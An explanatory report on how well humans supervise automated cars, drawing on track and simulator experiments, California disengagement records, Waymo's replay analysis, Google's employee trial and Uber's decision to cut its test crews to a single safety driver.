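Victor and colleagues tested whether reminders and better instructions could solve the problem in a real car. They put each of 106 Volvo employees, none of them test drivers or developers of automated driving, into a Volvo SUV on a Swedish test track. Special software drove the car behind a lead vehicle at about 43 mph. After 30 minutes, the lead vehicle swerved around either an inflatable car or a filled garbage bag in the lane, which left the participant about three seconds to respond.

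| | Instructions | Reminders | When the object appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (30 drivers) | Brief: supervise the car | None | The car braked by itself; 6 drivers steered away |
| Experiment 2 (16 drivers) | Two-page manual on the car's limits and the driver's responsibility | Warnings for looking away | The car did nothing; 5 drivers hit the bag |
| Experiment 3 (60 drivers) | Classroom training a week earlier, with the hazards the car would not handle | Warnings for looking away; half also had to keep their hands on the wheel | The car did nothing; 16 drivers hit the object |

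The first experiment produced strong complacency within half an hour. Eleven of the 30 drivers looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at a time, and the longest look away lasted 39.6 seconds. One driver was asleep when the inflatable car appeared, and afterwards pressed the accelerator when asked to brake. The instructions probably contributed to the complacency, because they said the car was designed to be able to drive itself for the whole route.

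In the second experiment, a message appeared if a driver looked away for more than 3.4 seconds, and these reminders eliminated looks longer than eight seconds. When the car drifted into the next lane halfway through the drive, 6 of the 16 drivers did not stop it. Fifteen minutes later, five drivers hit the garbage bag, although all five were looking at the road ahead throughout the last five seconds. None of them had their hands on the wheel. On a scale from 1 to 7, their trust in the car to handle the situation averaged 6.2, compared with 3.5 among the drivers who avoided the bag.

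These drivers saw the hazard but expected the car to deal with it. One was about to steer but held back, believing the car would go around the bag. The drivers' trust in the car delayed their decision to act. The vigilance decrement and complacency, in the sense of too little monitoring, do not describe this well, because the drivers were looking in the right place at the right time.

Detailed training did not remove the problem. In the third experiment, drivers were told explicitly that the car would not brake for some obstacles, and about 27 percent still crashed, compared with 31 percent in the second. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because some drivers in the third experiment met the inflatable car instead of the bag. *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving* (Pipkorn, 2022), a doctoral thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, analyzed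 the 76 drivers in these two experiments more closely and found that only those with high trust crashed. Requiring hands on the wheel did not change how the drivers responded.

The crash rate on real roads may be lower. The participants worked for the company that built the car, a backup driver sat in the vehicle, and some of those who crashed said the object was probably harmless because this was a controlled test. Two of the five who hit the bag in the second experiment said they had decided not to intervene. But safety drivers also work for a company whose car they have seen perform well, and that car usually goes around obstacles.

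### When the car asks the driver to take over

Other experiments on a Swedish test track had much better outcomes. Earlier simulator studies had found that people respond late and swerve abruptly just after automated driving, and that longer periods of automation make this worse. *Automation Aftereffects* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 17 Volvo employees in a car that seemed to drive itself, although a hidden driver steered it from the back seat. The participants played a game on a tablet for either 4.5 or 14 minutes. Then a tone, a tug of the seat belt and a message prompted them to take over, and several seconds later the vehicle ahead moved aside to reveal a zone of traffic cones.

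All participants took control well before the cones, and nobody crashed. They began steering at least as early as in manual driving, whether the automated period had been short or long. The only remaining aftereffects were that they drove slightly faster and accelerated slightly harder than in manual driving.

Pipkorn offers several reasons why simulators may exaggerate the danger. Drivers feel no real motion, which makes it harder to judge how the car is responding, and they know a crash will not hurt them. Researchers also stage their most extreme scenarios in simulators because staging them on a road would be unethical. In many of the earlier studies, drivers approached a broken-down car in their lane at more than 60 mph, while drivers approached the cones at about 40 mph. The 14 minutes may also have been too short for drivers to lose touch with driving.

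Realism can't be the whole explanation, however, because Victor's drivers crashed in a real car on a real track. Whether drivers were warned explains more. Pipkorn reports that the crash rate dropped to zero when the automation asked people to take over before the same kind of event in which Victor's drivers had crashed. Because of the request, they knew they had to deal with the obstacle themselves, and they were already driving when it appeared.

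Even a warning does not restore full attention at once. In Pipkorn's tests on public roads, people looked at the road ahead less than normal for up to 15 seconds after the warning, because they were also checking the dashboard and finding the controls. At 45 mph, a car covers almost 1,000 feet in 15 seconds.

This suggests that safety drivers will usually cope when the car alerts them in time. When the software does not notice its own error, they are more like Victor's drivers, who got no warning. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a 2026 simulator study, similarly found that drivers supervising a hands-off system reacted to hazards later than people driving manually, and with less time left before a collision.

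In one recent test on public roads, people did keep watching. Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues, in *How should drivers’ use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, put eight Dutch driving examiners in a car that appeared to drive itself through traffic jams. The examiners kept scanning the traffic and took over 43 times without any prompt. But they were experts in judging drivers, and the researchers had told them to monitor the system and say their thoughts aloud throughout. The car also asked them to take over about once every seven minutes, which would keep most people alert.

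### From volunteers to paid testers

None of these experiments reproduces a safety driver's job, and the differences could make safety drivers either more or less attentive than the participants. The students in the simulator had volunteered for course credit and risked nothing by missing a hazard, whereas a safety driver is trained and paid, and can kill someone by missing one. Safety drivers also work with unfinished software, so they may see it fail often enough to stay suspicious. Victor's participants had little reason for suspicion after thirty minutes of flawless driving.

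But the experiments also made watching easier than it is on the road. In the second simulator experiment, a dangerous car appeared every 38 or 75 seconds, depending on the group, far more often than a mature test car makes a dangerous mistake. The drives in Greenlee's and Victor's experiments lasted at most 40 minutes, a small part of a safety driver's shift. Participants in the simulator had no phones, and an experimenter rode in the car on the track.

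The experiments were also too short to show how trust builds over months, since no participant came back for a second week. After half an hour on an unfamiliar track, more than a quarter of Victor's drivers trusted the car to handle an obstacle, and months on the same streets could persuade more of them. But months of watching the same car could also teach a person exactly where it fails. The evidence that can distinguish between these possibilities comes from professional test drivers and from companies' trials with their own employees, not from short experiments with volunteers.

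## How well do professional test drivers catch the car's mistakes?

Safety drivers usually take control within about a second when the car alerts them that automated driving is ending. There is much less evidence on how well they catch mistakes the car does not detect, because companies record takeovers but rarely record when a driver should have taken over and did not.

The main public record comes from California, which requires companies testing there to report disengagements every year. Eleven companies had reported 5,326 by January 2017, according to *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California*.

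### Reaction times in California

Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, analyzed the reports for September 2014 to November 2015. Seven companies filed them, though Google drove 92 percent of the 460,000 automated miles. The state defined reaction time as the time from the alert that the technology had failed until the driver took manual control. Only Google and Mercedes-Benz gave exact times, while other companies wrote only that their drivers took less than some limit, such as one second. Drivers took 0.83 seconds on average across 165 system failures at Google and 0.84 seconds across 487 at Mercedes-Benz. At 45 mph, a car covers about 55 feet in that time.

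At Mercedes-Benz, the standard deviation of response times was 0.90 seconds, larger than the mean, which suggests that some takeovers were much slower than average.

Mercedes-Benz cars disengaged about once a mile and Google's about once every 900 miles, yet their drivers' average reaction times were nearly identical. This suggests that people respond to an alert about equally fast whether alerts are common or rare. Within each company, reaction times rose as the fleet covered more miles, which Dixit and colleagues attribute to growing trust in the car. But the correlations were only 0.12 and 0.16, so accumulated miles account for less than 3 percent of the variation in either company. New drivers or new test routes could also produce a trend that small.

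Dinges and Durisek (2019), in *Automated Vehicle Disengagement Reaction Time Compared to Human Brake Reaction Time*, compared the disengagement reaction times reported in California from 2015 through 2017 with experiments on how quickly people brake in cars and on motorcycles. They note that California required reaction times only in early versions of the annual report, which limits how far the comparison applies to more recent test cars.

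Drivers who take over quickly may still steer badly. For the Mineta Transportation Institute report *Analysis of Disengagements in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, Favaro, Eurich and colleagues (2019) tested 40 ordinary drivers, not professionals, in a driving simulator. The automation handed back control without warning as the car entered an S-shaped curve, and the drivers had to stay in their lane. They drifted out of it in 69 percent of cases, but all except one participant described the takeover as successful. The car's maximum distance from the center of the lane averaged 3 feet at 55 mph and 6.5 feet at 65 mph.

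Trained drivers would probably do better. But California's reaction times were measured only until the driver took control, so they don't cover what the car did next. The Mineta report's review of earlier experiments also shows that researchers stop timing at different points. In one experiment, people looked back at the road about 1.4 seconds after being asked to take over but took between 5.7 and 7.8 seconds to get their hands on the wheel. Either figure could be reported elsewhere as the "response time".

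### Mistakes without a takeover

A driver's reaction time can be measured only if the car gives an alert. According to *Many causes for disengagement from highly automated driving*, an article by the German vehicle inspection company DEKRA, drivers initiated more than 80 percent of the disengagements that companies reported in California from 2014 to 2019. Reports on these takeovers don't show how long the hazard was visible before the driver acted. The reaction times therefore mostly describe cases in which the car had already detected its own problem.

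Unprompted takeovers matter more for safety than prompted ones. Waymo reported 110 disengagements over 1.45 million miles in California in 2019, according to *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators*. Sixty-one involved perception problems, such as failing to detect an object correctly, and these often occur without an alert.

If the ADS makes a dangerous mistake and the safety driver doesn't notice, there is no disengagement to report. If the other road user swerves or a collision is avoided by luck, there is no crash to report either. Missed mistakes are therefore reported only when they end in a collision, and the crash reports do not show whether an attentive safety driver could have prevented it.

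Dixit and colleagues list 12 crashes between September 2014 and February 2016, and the automated car was at fault in one. In that crash, a Google car hit a vehicle that it had predicted would give way, and the person at the wheel had not taken over from the automated driving system. This is the only clear miss by a test driver in the list, but the list leaves out missed hazards that didn't end in a collision.

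*Crash and disengagement data of autonomous vehicles on public roads in California* (Sinha, Chand and colleagues, 2021) covers a larger set of 259 crashes up to March 2020. The automated car was at fault in 12 percent, or about 31. Only 54 percent of all the crashes happened in automated mode, though, and the recorded mode can be misleading. Vasquez's steering switched off the ADS 0.02 seconds before her car hit Herzberg, so a record of only the mode at impact would list the Tempe crash as manual driving.

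Dividing crashes by disengagements doesn't show how often test drivers miss the car's mistakes. *Mixed-Effects Model to Assess the Effect of Disengagements on Speed* cites an analysis by Boggs and colleagues of 159,840 disengagements and 124 crashes in California, a ratio of 0.08 percent. That isn't a miss rate, because most disengagements prevented nothing, and in most of the crashes that researchers have classified, another road user was at fault.

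The companies also write these reports themselves. Sinha and colleagues spent more than three months turning them into a usable dataset, partly because some were handwritten and others contained subjective answers. Not every company gave individual records, and only some of the records included a reaction time. In *Autonomous vehicles’ disengagements* (2018), Favarò, Eurich and Nader reviewed the reports from 2014 to 2017, called the data fragmented and found several shortcomings in the state's rules.

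### Replaying a takeover in simulation

A developer can learn more from a takeover by simulating what the car would have done without it. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes how Waymo does this. Engineers take the sensor recordings and the car's position, speed and acceleration just before the safety driver took over. They then run the same version of the software that was in the car on this data to simulate the next few seconds of driving.

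The engineers then compare the simulated car's path with the recorded paths of everyone nearby. If the car and another road user occupy the same place at the same time, they might have collided had the safety driver not taken over. But other road users might also have behaved differently without the takeover. Suppose the car starts slowing for a pedestrian who isn't going to cross, and the safety driver takes over and returns to the original speed. The driver behind never has to brake, so in the simulation their vehicle hits the slowing test car, although a real driver would probably have braked.

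Waymo replaces the other person's recorded movement with a model of how people brake or swerve to avoid a collision, including their reaction time. If contact still occurs, the engineers estimate its severity from the speed, the angle and what the car hit.

Schwall and colleagues applied the method to 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove with safety drivers around Phoenix in 2019. They found 27 takeovers that, according to the simulation, prevented contact with another road user. In four of these events, a vehicle tried to pass on the right while the Waymo car was slowing to turn right. The safety driver took over each time, but in the simulation the Waymo car continued its turn and the two vehicles collided.

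In another event, a vehicle came toward the Waymo car late at night on the wrong side of the road. In the simulation, the Waymo car braked to a stop in its lane, and the other vehicle hit it at 29 mph. It is debatable whether the software made a mistake. The simulation measures whether the human did better than the software, even when another driver created the danger. Nearly all of the real and simulated contacts involved a traffic violation or other error by another road user.

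More than 99.9 percent of disengagements led to no contact in simulation. Since 27 did lead to contact, Waymo's safety drivers must have switched off automated driving more than 27,000 times, or at least once every 226 miles. That is nearly 60 times as often as the one disengagement per 13,182 miles that Waymo reported to California for the same year. But the roads were different, and Schwall and colleagues counted every switch-off, while California asks only for safety-related ones.

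An earlier result from Google, whose self-driving project later became Waymo, looks very different because it included only takeovers that safety required. Google simulated 69 such takeovers in California in 2014 and 2015 and concluded that 13, or 19 percent, would have ended in a collision, compared with less than 0.1 percent in Phoenix. Comparing by distance is fairer. Google's drivers averted one collision per 33,000 miles, and Waymo's averted one contact per 226,000 miles. The need for a safety driver to prevent a collision apparently became about seven times rarer, though the roads and probably the simulation methods had changed too.

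The replays depend on Waymo's model of human behavior, which is not public. For the published results, the model gave one response to each situation, but real people's responses vary. Some of the 27 collisions might not have happened, and a distracted driver might have caused others that the simulation ruled out. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities. They also say that 6.1 million miles are too few to draw conclusions about crashes that cause serious injuries, and none of the 27 was that severe. We can therefore learn little from the data about failures like the one in Tempe.

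A replay is also possible only after a takeover, so replays can show that a safety driver's intervention was necessary, but not how often drivers failed to intervene when they should have. Schwall and colleagues expect Waymo's safety drivers to avoid collisions better than people driving ordinary cars, because the company picks drivers with good records, trains them and monitors them for drowsiness. That is plausible, but a list of successful takeovers can't confirm it.

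### A better car can be riskier to supervise

The number that the records lack is the share of dangerous failures that the human misses. Its importance is clear from the argument of Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*. They point out that the safety of a road test depends on how often the ADS fails and on how well the person supervising it copes with failures of that frequency. In its simplest form:

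crash rate = rate of dangerous ADS failures × chance that the human misses one

A miss includes reacting too late or in the wrong way. The two factors are connected because people supervise less well when failures are rare. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the possible effect.

| Stage of development (invented numbers) | Dangerous failures | Share the human misses | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
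| Early | 1 per 100 miles | 0.1% | 1 per 100,000 miles |
| Middle | 1 per 1,000 miles | 2% | 1 per 50,000 miles |
| Late | 1 per 10,000 miles | 10% | 1 per 100,000 miles |

Between the early and middle stages, the software becomes ten times better, but the crash rate doubles. By the late stage, the software is a hundred times better than at the start, but the test is no safer.

Koopman and Osyk use the term "valley of degraded supervision" for the stage of development when a car's failures are rare enough for the driver to lose focus but still common enough to cause many crashes. Before this stage, the car fails so often that the driver expects the next failure at any moment, and the main risks are responding badly and getting tired. Once failures become rarer still, the car is nearly safe enough by itself, so even a fairly inattentive driver adds enough protection.

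The valley exists only if the miss rate rises by a larger factor than the failure rate falls. If failures become ten times rarer and the miss rate rises tenfold, the number of crashes stays the same. In the table, the miss rate first rises twentyfold, so crashes double, and then fivefold, so crashes halve. If it rose only threefold at each stage, every improvement in the software would make testing safer, even though the driver paid less attention.

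The rise also has a limit, because the share of failures a driver misses can't exceed 100 percent. Once the hypothetical car fails less than once per 100,000 miles, it crashes less often than it did at the start of testing, even if the safety driver catches none of its failures.

A car can therefore be riskier to supervise than an earlier version was, but this doesn't justify removing the safety driver. At the middle stage, a driver who catches 98 percent of failures reduces crashes from one every 1,000 miles to one every 50,000. However, the 2 percent the driver misses now cause more harm than before.

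The formula leaves out crashes that the safety driver causes by taking over unnecessarily or badly. It also treats all failures alike, although a car that stops for no reason is easier to handle than one that fails to detect a pedestrian.

### Has anyone measured the miss rate?

Koopman and Osyk drew their curves with hypothetical data, so the valley is a hypothesis about safety drivers. The vigilance experiments support it somewhat, but failures in those experiments were far more frequent than in a mature test car. About 27 percent of the trained drivers on Victor's test track hit an object, far more than the 0.1 percent in the table's first row. However, they were not professional test drivers and had never seen the car fail in that way.

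Waymo's Phoenix data allow a rough estimate of how often professional safety drivers miss preventable contacts. Drivers were at the wheel in 19 real contacts and, according to the simulation, prevented 27 others. If an attentive driver could have prevented all 19, the miss rate was 19 out of 46, or 41 percent. If nobody could have prevented any of them, it was zero. The true rate is far below 41 percent, because in most of the 19 contacts another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind, often while the Waymo car was standing still.

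The Phoenix data are compatible with a miss rate near zero. But even if the drivers caught all 27 failures, the data do not rule out the 10 percent miss rate in the table's last row, because drivers who miss one failure in ten would still catch 27 in a row about 6 percent of the time.

Collecting more data on how often drivers miss the car's mistakes gets harder as the car improves. At Waymo's 2019 rate of one averted contact per 226,000 miles, a fleet whose drivers missed 1 percent of these events would drive about 23 million miles for each miss. To tell whether the miss rate was rising, a company would need several misses at each stage of development, while the software kept changing. A company could instead make the car fail on purpose on a closed track, but drivers who know they are being tested may watch more carefully than they do on the road.

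At the same rate, a safety driver who covers 200 miles per shift (an assumption) would prevent a contact by taking over about once in 1,130 shifts, or nearly five years of full-time work. Many drivers would leave the job before that happened. But Waymo's drivers took over for some reason about once per shift. Those takeovers keep drivers used to the movements and may remind them that the car is imperfect, so their attention might decline more slowly than the rarity of dangerous failures suggests.

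A driver's miss rate could also rise without any change in the driver, if the failures change. DEKRA reports that system-initiated disengagements in California became rarer as companies gained experience, while driver-initiated ones increased slightly. If engineers are best at removing the faults that the car can detect, a larger share of the remaining failures will come without an alert. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a driver misses no failures that come with an alert and 2 percent of those that come without one. If the share without an alert grows from 20 to 80 percent, the driver's overall miss rate rises from 0.4 to 1.6 percent. The California reports cannot show whether this happened, because most disengagements are not dangerous failures.

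The increase in driver-initiated takeovers might instead be a good sign. Thomas Wagner of DEKRA suggests that drivers may have learned the system's limits with experience, though he also mentions falling confidence in the technology. Drivers who learn where the car tends to fail could keep their miss rate low as failures become rarer, in which case there might be no valley.

*Waymo's Fatigue Risk Management Framework*, by Favaro', Hutchings and colleagues, comes from a company with more than ten years of experience running such tests. It treats as well established that people pay less attention as automation improves, but says more research is needed to measure how strong the effect is in driving. It also warns about industry guidance that allows less specialized training for drivers of late-stage prototypes, because these cars give the driver less to do. Koopman and Osyk's model leads to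 the same advice. If safety falls for a time as the car improves, a company that relaxes its supervision when the car starts to drive well will do so just as safety begins to fall.

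## What did Google learn from employees who stopped watching the road?

Google found that within weeks, drivers stop supervising a car that drives itself well on highways, even after promising in writing to watch the road. In late 2012 and early 2013, it lent self-driving cars to employees from outside the project and filmed them at the wheel. Some used their phones, one put on makeup and one fell asleep. The company dropped its planned driver-assistance product and set out to build a car that never needs its passenger to take over. Its public accounts of the trial contain anecdotes and a few video clips but no figures on how often people looked away.

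### Signed promises and cameras

By August 2012, Google's cars had covered more than 300,000 miles without an accident under computer control, according to Google's *The self-driving car logs more miles on new wheels*. Project staff had been riding in pairs, but the company announced that some would soon ride alone, for example to commute.

That autumn it also recruited volunteers from the rest of the company. Waymo's *Why we’re aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015), originally a Google project report, describes how the volunteers drove a Lexus SUV to the freeway themselves, merged, settled into one lane and switched on the automation. Google told them that the technology was at an early stage and that they had to pay attention all the time, ready to take over at any moment. They signed forms promising to do this and knew that cameras were recording them.

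Project director Chris Urmson added in his 2015 talk *How a driverless car sees the road* that the volunteers had two hours of training. John Krafcik, who became the project's chief executive in 2015, described the rules more sternly in a speech published by Waymo (2019), the separate company the project had become. Drivers could take their hands off the wheel but not their eyes off the road, and anyone the cameras caught breaking the rules would lose the car.

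The volunteers liked the cars. One woman said she now had the energy to exercise and cook dinner after work. A Porsche owner who had called the idea stupid later said everyone should have such a car.

But the videos worried the engineers. One man noticed that his phone battery was low and, at 65 mph, turned around to get a laptop out of his backpack, then turned around again for the charging cable. Dave (2017) reported in *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel* that other clips showed people napping, putting on makeup and fiddling with their phones at up to 56 mph. Nobody crashed, according to Mbeya News' *Google’s Next Phase in Driverless Cars* (2014), a copy of a New York Times article.

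### Conflicting accounts of the trial

Google and Waymo have told this story many times, and the details vary. Vanian's *How Google Tests Self-Driving Cars* (2016) and Business Insider's *Waymo CEO John Krafcik explains why systems like Tesla's Autopilot could be a 'big problem'* report two more versions.

| Account | Date of the trial | Participants | Lapses described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, October 2015 | Autumn 2012 | Volunteers, number not given | Laptop search at 65 mph |
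| Urmson, 2015 talk | 2013 | 100 | Laptop search at 65 mph |
| Vanian, quoting Urmson, May 2016 | Not given | 140 | None |
| Business Insider, quoting Krafcik, September 2017 | 2012 | Not given | Repeated loss of focus |
| Dave, on clips Krafcik showed, October 2017 | 2013 | Not given | Napping, makeup, phones |
| Waymo, Krafcik's speech, September 2019 | Early 2013 | "Dozens" | Texting, makeup, laptop, a driver asleep |

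The dates are compatible if the trial started in autumn 2012 and ran into early 2013. The numbers are harder to reconcile, though the figure of 140 may include employees who tried the cars later.

The accounts also differ on why Google changed course. Krafcik told reporters that the company decided to focus on full autonomy a couple of days after the nap. Urmson, who ran the project at the time, described a general pattern of inattention in his talk, as did the 2015 report, and neither mentioned a nap. Google may have preferred not to publicize a sleeping driver while it was testing on public roads. Or people may have given the nap more importance as they retold the story, since Krafcik joined two years after it happened.

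Inattention was probably not the only reason Google turned away from highway driving. According to the 2015 report, the chance to help people who cannot drive also persuaded the company. In 2014, Google co-founder Sergey Brin dismissed the driver-assistance systems of Mercedes, BMW and Volvo as not fitting Google's mission of "being transformative". An undated Rockefeller Foundation account of a ride in one of the cars, apparently from spring 2014, puts the team's move from freeways to city streets about a year and a half earlier. If that is right, Google was already moving away from highway driving when the trial began, and the videos may have settled a decision it had partly made.

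### Why Google gave up on handovers

Google had planned a car that would drive itself on highways under the owner's supervision, and called it "AutoPilot" internally. Krafcik said it looked like a quick way to get to market. The videos showed that owners would not supervise it, and Google concluded that warnings would not be enough.

The 2015 report calls this the "Handoff Problem". It cites a Virginia Tech study in which drivers needed five to eight seconds to regain control safely. In another study it cites, by the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, some drivers took up to 17 seconds to respond to an alert. At 65 mph, a car travels about 480 to 760 feet in five to eight seconds and 1,600 feet in 17. Even after taking the wheel, a driver may not know what is happening around the car. Krafcik told reporters that people who have to take over "have lost contextual awareness".

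Improving the software would not help, because the better it drives, the less the car's owner watches the road. This relationship was central to Urmson's talk, and Koopman and Osyk later modeled it for safety drivers. If it holds for customers, a maker of supervised cars cannot count on each software improvement to make the car safer.

Urmson also argued that driver assistance would never develop into full self-driving, and compared the attempt to learning to fly by practicing jumping. He estimated that human drivers make a mistake that leads to an accident about once every 100,000 miles, so an assistance system has to act correctly only about that often. A self-driving system makes about ten decisions a second, or 1,000 per mile. Over 100,000 miles, that is 100 million decisions, compared with about one for the assistance system.

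The calculation exaggerates the gap because it treats all decisions as equally hard, when most of the 100 million are decisions to carry on as before. Tesla's history also weakens the comparison with jumping, since the company sold supervised automation for about a decade and then began driverless rides in Texas in 2026. But getting there took Tesla a long time, and Urmson's argument about attention doesn't depend on whether he was right about the engineering.

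### A car without a steering wheel

In May 2014, Google announced a two-seat electric prototype with buttons to start and stop but no steering wheel or pedals. Google planned to build about a hundred, according to its *Just press go*. It limited the car to 25 mph and intended it for cities and suburbs instead of highways.

California's rules at the time required manual controls for testing on public roads. The prototypes therefore carried safety drivers and had a removable steering wheel, accelerator and brake pedal when they reached the streets of Mountain View in 2015 (Urmson, 2015, *Green lights for our self-driving vehicle prototypes*).

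The first public-road ride without a safety driver took place in Austin, Texas, on October 20, 2015, according to Waymo (2016). The passenger, Steve Mahan, is legally blind. Waymo's *On the road with self-driving car user number one* (2016) recounts that he first sat in the driver's seat of a Google car in 2012, with a test driver beside him and a police escort, and rode again in a closed parking lot in 2014. This time he rode alone from a park to a doctor's office. KERA News (2016) reported that the car had no steering wheel or pedals.

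The company did not announce the ride until December 2016. The trip showed that Google was willing to send a car out with nobody able to take over, but one trip is almost no evidence of how often the car would fail. Two years after the ride, Waymo announced regular testing without anyone at the wheel.

### Was the inference sound?

The trial is good evidence that a promise, a short training session and a camera do not keep commuters attentive. Vasquez was also on camera when she looked away. But no public account of the trial describes an employee who needed to take over and failed. The videos showed inattention, and Google's evidence about slow takeovers came from other people's studies.

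Google also did not publish a comparison with ordinary driving. People text, put on makeup and fall asleep while driving ordinary cars too, and a driver who falls asleep may even be safer in a car that keeps its lane. To judge the product, Google would have needed to know whether supervised cars crash more often than manual ones, and a trial of about a hundred people over a few weeks was far too small to measure that.

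A rare lapse can still matter to a company that hopes to sell many cars. Suppose 100 employees each made ten trips a week for three weeks, and one of them fell asleep once in those 3,000 trips. At that rate, a million owners making ten trips a week would fall asleep more than 3,000 times a week. The estimate is very rough, because it rests on one event and invented trip numbers, but it shows why a single nap could alarm Google without proving much about the average driver.

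The other weakness is that Google's accounts describe no system that warned drivers when they looked away. Cameras recorded them, and any punishment came later. The 2015 report says that the company "did spend some time thinking" about features to keep people engaged, but it describes no trial of them, so its conclusion that they would fail was a prediction.

Later experiments suggest that Google's pessimism was justified for failures the car does not notice but too strong for handovers it can announce early. On Victor's test track, warnings stopped drivers from looking away for long, so a similar system would probably have interrupted the laptop search. But some of those drivers still hit an obstacle they were looking at, because monitoring drivers cannot make them doubt the car. When the car gave Pipkorn's participants several seconds' notice to take over, none of them crashed.

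Waymo also had a commercial reason to tell the story. Krafcik first showed the clips to reporters in October 2017, while Waymo was preparing a driverless service and rivals were selling supervised cars. Waymo had also argued publicly against allowing handovers between automated systems and people. But Google had earlier abandoned what Krafcik called a quick route to market, and Business Insider reports that several executives left in 2016 for companies that wanted to launch sooner with semi-autonomous cars. These losses make it less likely that Google invented the problem to suit its strategy.

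### The case for supervised automation

Companies that chose supervised automation argue that it can prevent crashes now and that the car can keep drivers attentive. In 2014, Mercedes was already selling a traffic-jam system that switched off if the driver's hands left the wheel for more than ten seconds. In *Google's self-driving car project stopped working on a system*, Matousek likens Cadillac's Super Cruise to the product Google dropped. Super Cruise uses a camera to check whether the driver is facing the road.

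Tesla introduced Autopilot in October 2015. A driver using it died in a collision with a truck in 2016, and the NTSB found that Autopilot had contributed to the crash by letting him go for long periods without steering or watching the road. Tesla tightened its limits on hands-off driving in September 2016, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, said the new limits would most likely have prevented the death.

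Business Insider also cites an NHTSA finding that Tesla crash rates fell 40 percent after the company installed Autopilot. This is weak evidence about supervision, because the figure covers all driving, including when Autopilot was off, and other changes to the cars could have caused the drop.

At the end of his talk, Urmson agreed that driver assistance could "save a lot of lives in the interim", but he objected that it could not help a blind passenger or reduce crashes as much as a self-driving car. The two sides therefore disagree less about whether driver assistance makes people lose focus than about whether it can still be safer than ordinary driving when it does.

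### Why Google kept its own safety drivers

After its employees failed to keep watching the road, Google continued to pay test drivers to do so. In January 2016, three months after Mahan's ride, it still had test drivers in the program, with 55 cars on public streets, and was averaging 10,000 to 15,000 automated miles a week, according to Google (2016).

The company tested on the road because no laboratory or test track could reproduce everything a car meets in traffic, as Waymo's *A record month in miles* (2016) explains. Until the software could cope alone, the alternatives to a safety driver were testing with no backup or not testing on the road. An imperfect safety driver is better than either if the testing is worth doing.

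That position is consistent with dropping the consumer product. A customer would have had to supervise the car for as long as they owned it, while a developer needs safety drivers only until the car can drive without them. Safety drivers are also paid to watch the road, and their employer can train, monitor and replace them, whereas a commuter with free hands has every reason to do something else.

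But Urmson made no exception for professionals when he said that better technology makes the driver less reliable. His claim implies that Google's own safety drivers would also watch less closely as the cars improved. Google has not published data showing whether they did.

Carrier Management (2017) carried a disputed Bloomberg story that trained engineers supervising Ford's test cars were dozing off, despite buzzers, vibrating seats, shaking steering wheels and a colleague assigned to watch them. Raj Nair, Ford's product development chief, told Bloomberg that it was "human nature" to trust the vehicle more and more. *Ford engineers falling asleep at the wheel* (ITS International, 2017) reports that Ford then denied its engineers had fallen asleep, but confirmed that it would not sell Level 3 cars, which let drivers stop watching the road until the car alerts them to take over.

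## Is one person in the car enough, or are two needed?

A second person probably makes testing safer while the software still fails often, and adds much less once dangerous failures are rare. Uber cut its crews from two people to one about five months before the Tempe crash and went back to two afterwards. Waymo had let some drivers work alone since 2015, but paired them on night shifts after one fell asleep on a freeway. The argument for two people relies mostly on episodes like these, accounts from former drivers, and reasoning about what a second person would have done.

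### The job in the passenger seat

According to Brad Ideas' *Safety Drivers for Robocars*, Google popularized the two-person crew, which it adopted from teams in the DARPA Grand Challenge, a US military contest for driverless vehicles. The second operator usually sits beside the safety driver with a laptop, monitors the software and takes notes for the engineers.

A pair can have an advantage over a lone driver if the two are talking, because the second operator can check the sensor display on the laptop and tell the driver whether the car has detected a pedestrian on the curb. Toyota told Jalopnik that its crews were "in constant verbal communication" (*Almost Everyone Uses Two People For Testing Autonomous Cars Except Uber*).

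But a second operator who is reading a laptop isn't watching the road, so they help watch for hazards only some of the time. Companies have disagreed about whether watching the road is part of the second operator's job. Ryan Kelley, a former Uber safety driver in Pittsburgh, told CityLab (2018) that his partners watched the sidewalks for people about to dart into traffic. Uber's spokesperson replied that the passenger-seat operator was there to take notes and had never been responsible for safety.

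### Why Uber went down to one

In its first year of testing, Uber drove more than a million automated miles and gave more than 30,000 rides, always with two employees in the car, according to TribLive's *Uber unveils second generation self-driving car in Pittsburgh*. In September and October 2017, Uber merged the two jobs into one. Vasquez, who had started training as a second operator, switched to training as a lone driver on October 25.

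Uber gave several reasons for cutting from two operators to one. It told the NTSB that a new tablet had made tagging simple enough for one person, and that the change let it put more test cars on the road. Eric Meyhofer, who ran the self-driving division, said in Claims Journal's *Uber Nearing Self-Driving Cars Without Human Backup Driver* (2018) that the cars had improved enough to remove one person and that the driver entered data only in rare cases. An unnamed source in Route Fifty's *Uber Has Terminated Its Self-driving Car Operators In Pittsburgh* (2018) said the company described the change as a step in going from two operators to none, and admitted that it saved money.

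Uber's spokesperson gave CityLab another explanation, saying testing had shown that engineers could annotate each takeover from the car's logs after it returned to base. This is hard to reconcile with what Uber told the NTSB. If the logs were enough, drivers didn't need to tag anything on the road, yet Uber gave them a tablet for that purpose.

The spokesperson said Uber tested whether it could do without the second operator's notes. She did not mention testing whether a lone driver caught as many of the car's mistakes as two people did. According to Fortune (2018), the New York Times reported that Uber switched to one operator despite some employees' safety concerns.

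### What the NTSB made of the change

The NTSB accepted that the tablet made tagging simpler but found that the lone operator still had more to do than before, because they now had to look away from the road to use it. It also found that Uber had removed a layer of safety by dropping the second operator, who could have spotted and acted on a hazard and whose presence would have reminded the driver of the job. Uber made this worse by not reviewing its cabin videos, which left nobody inside or outside the car checking on the driver.

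The extra workload doesn't explain the Tempe crash, because Vasquez made no entry on the tablet in the 19 minutes before it. The absence of a second operator matters more. Vasquez looked down for nearly 11 minutes in total, and few people would watch a television show for that long beside a coworker who might report them, as Uber encouraged its operators to do. If her lawyers are right that she was reading work messages, a second operator could have read them for her.

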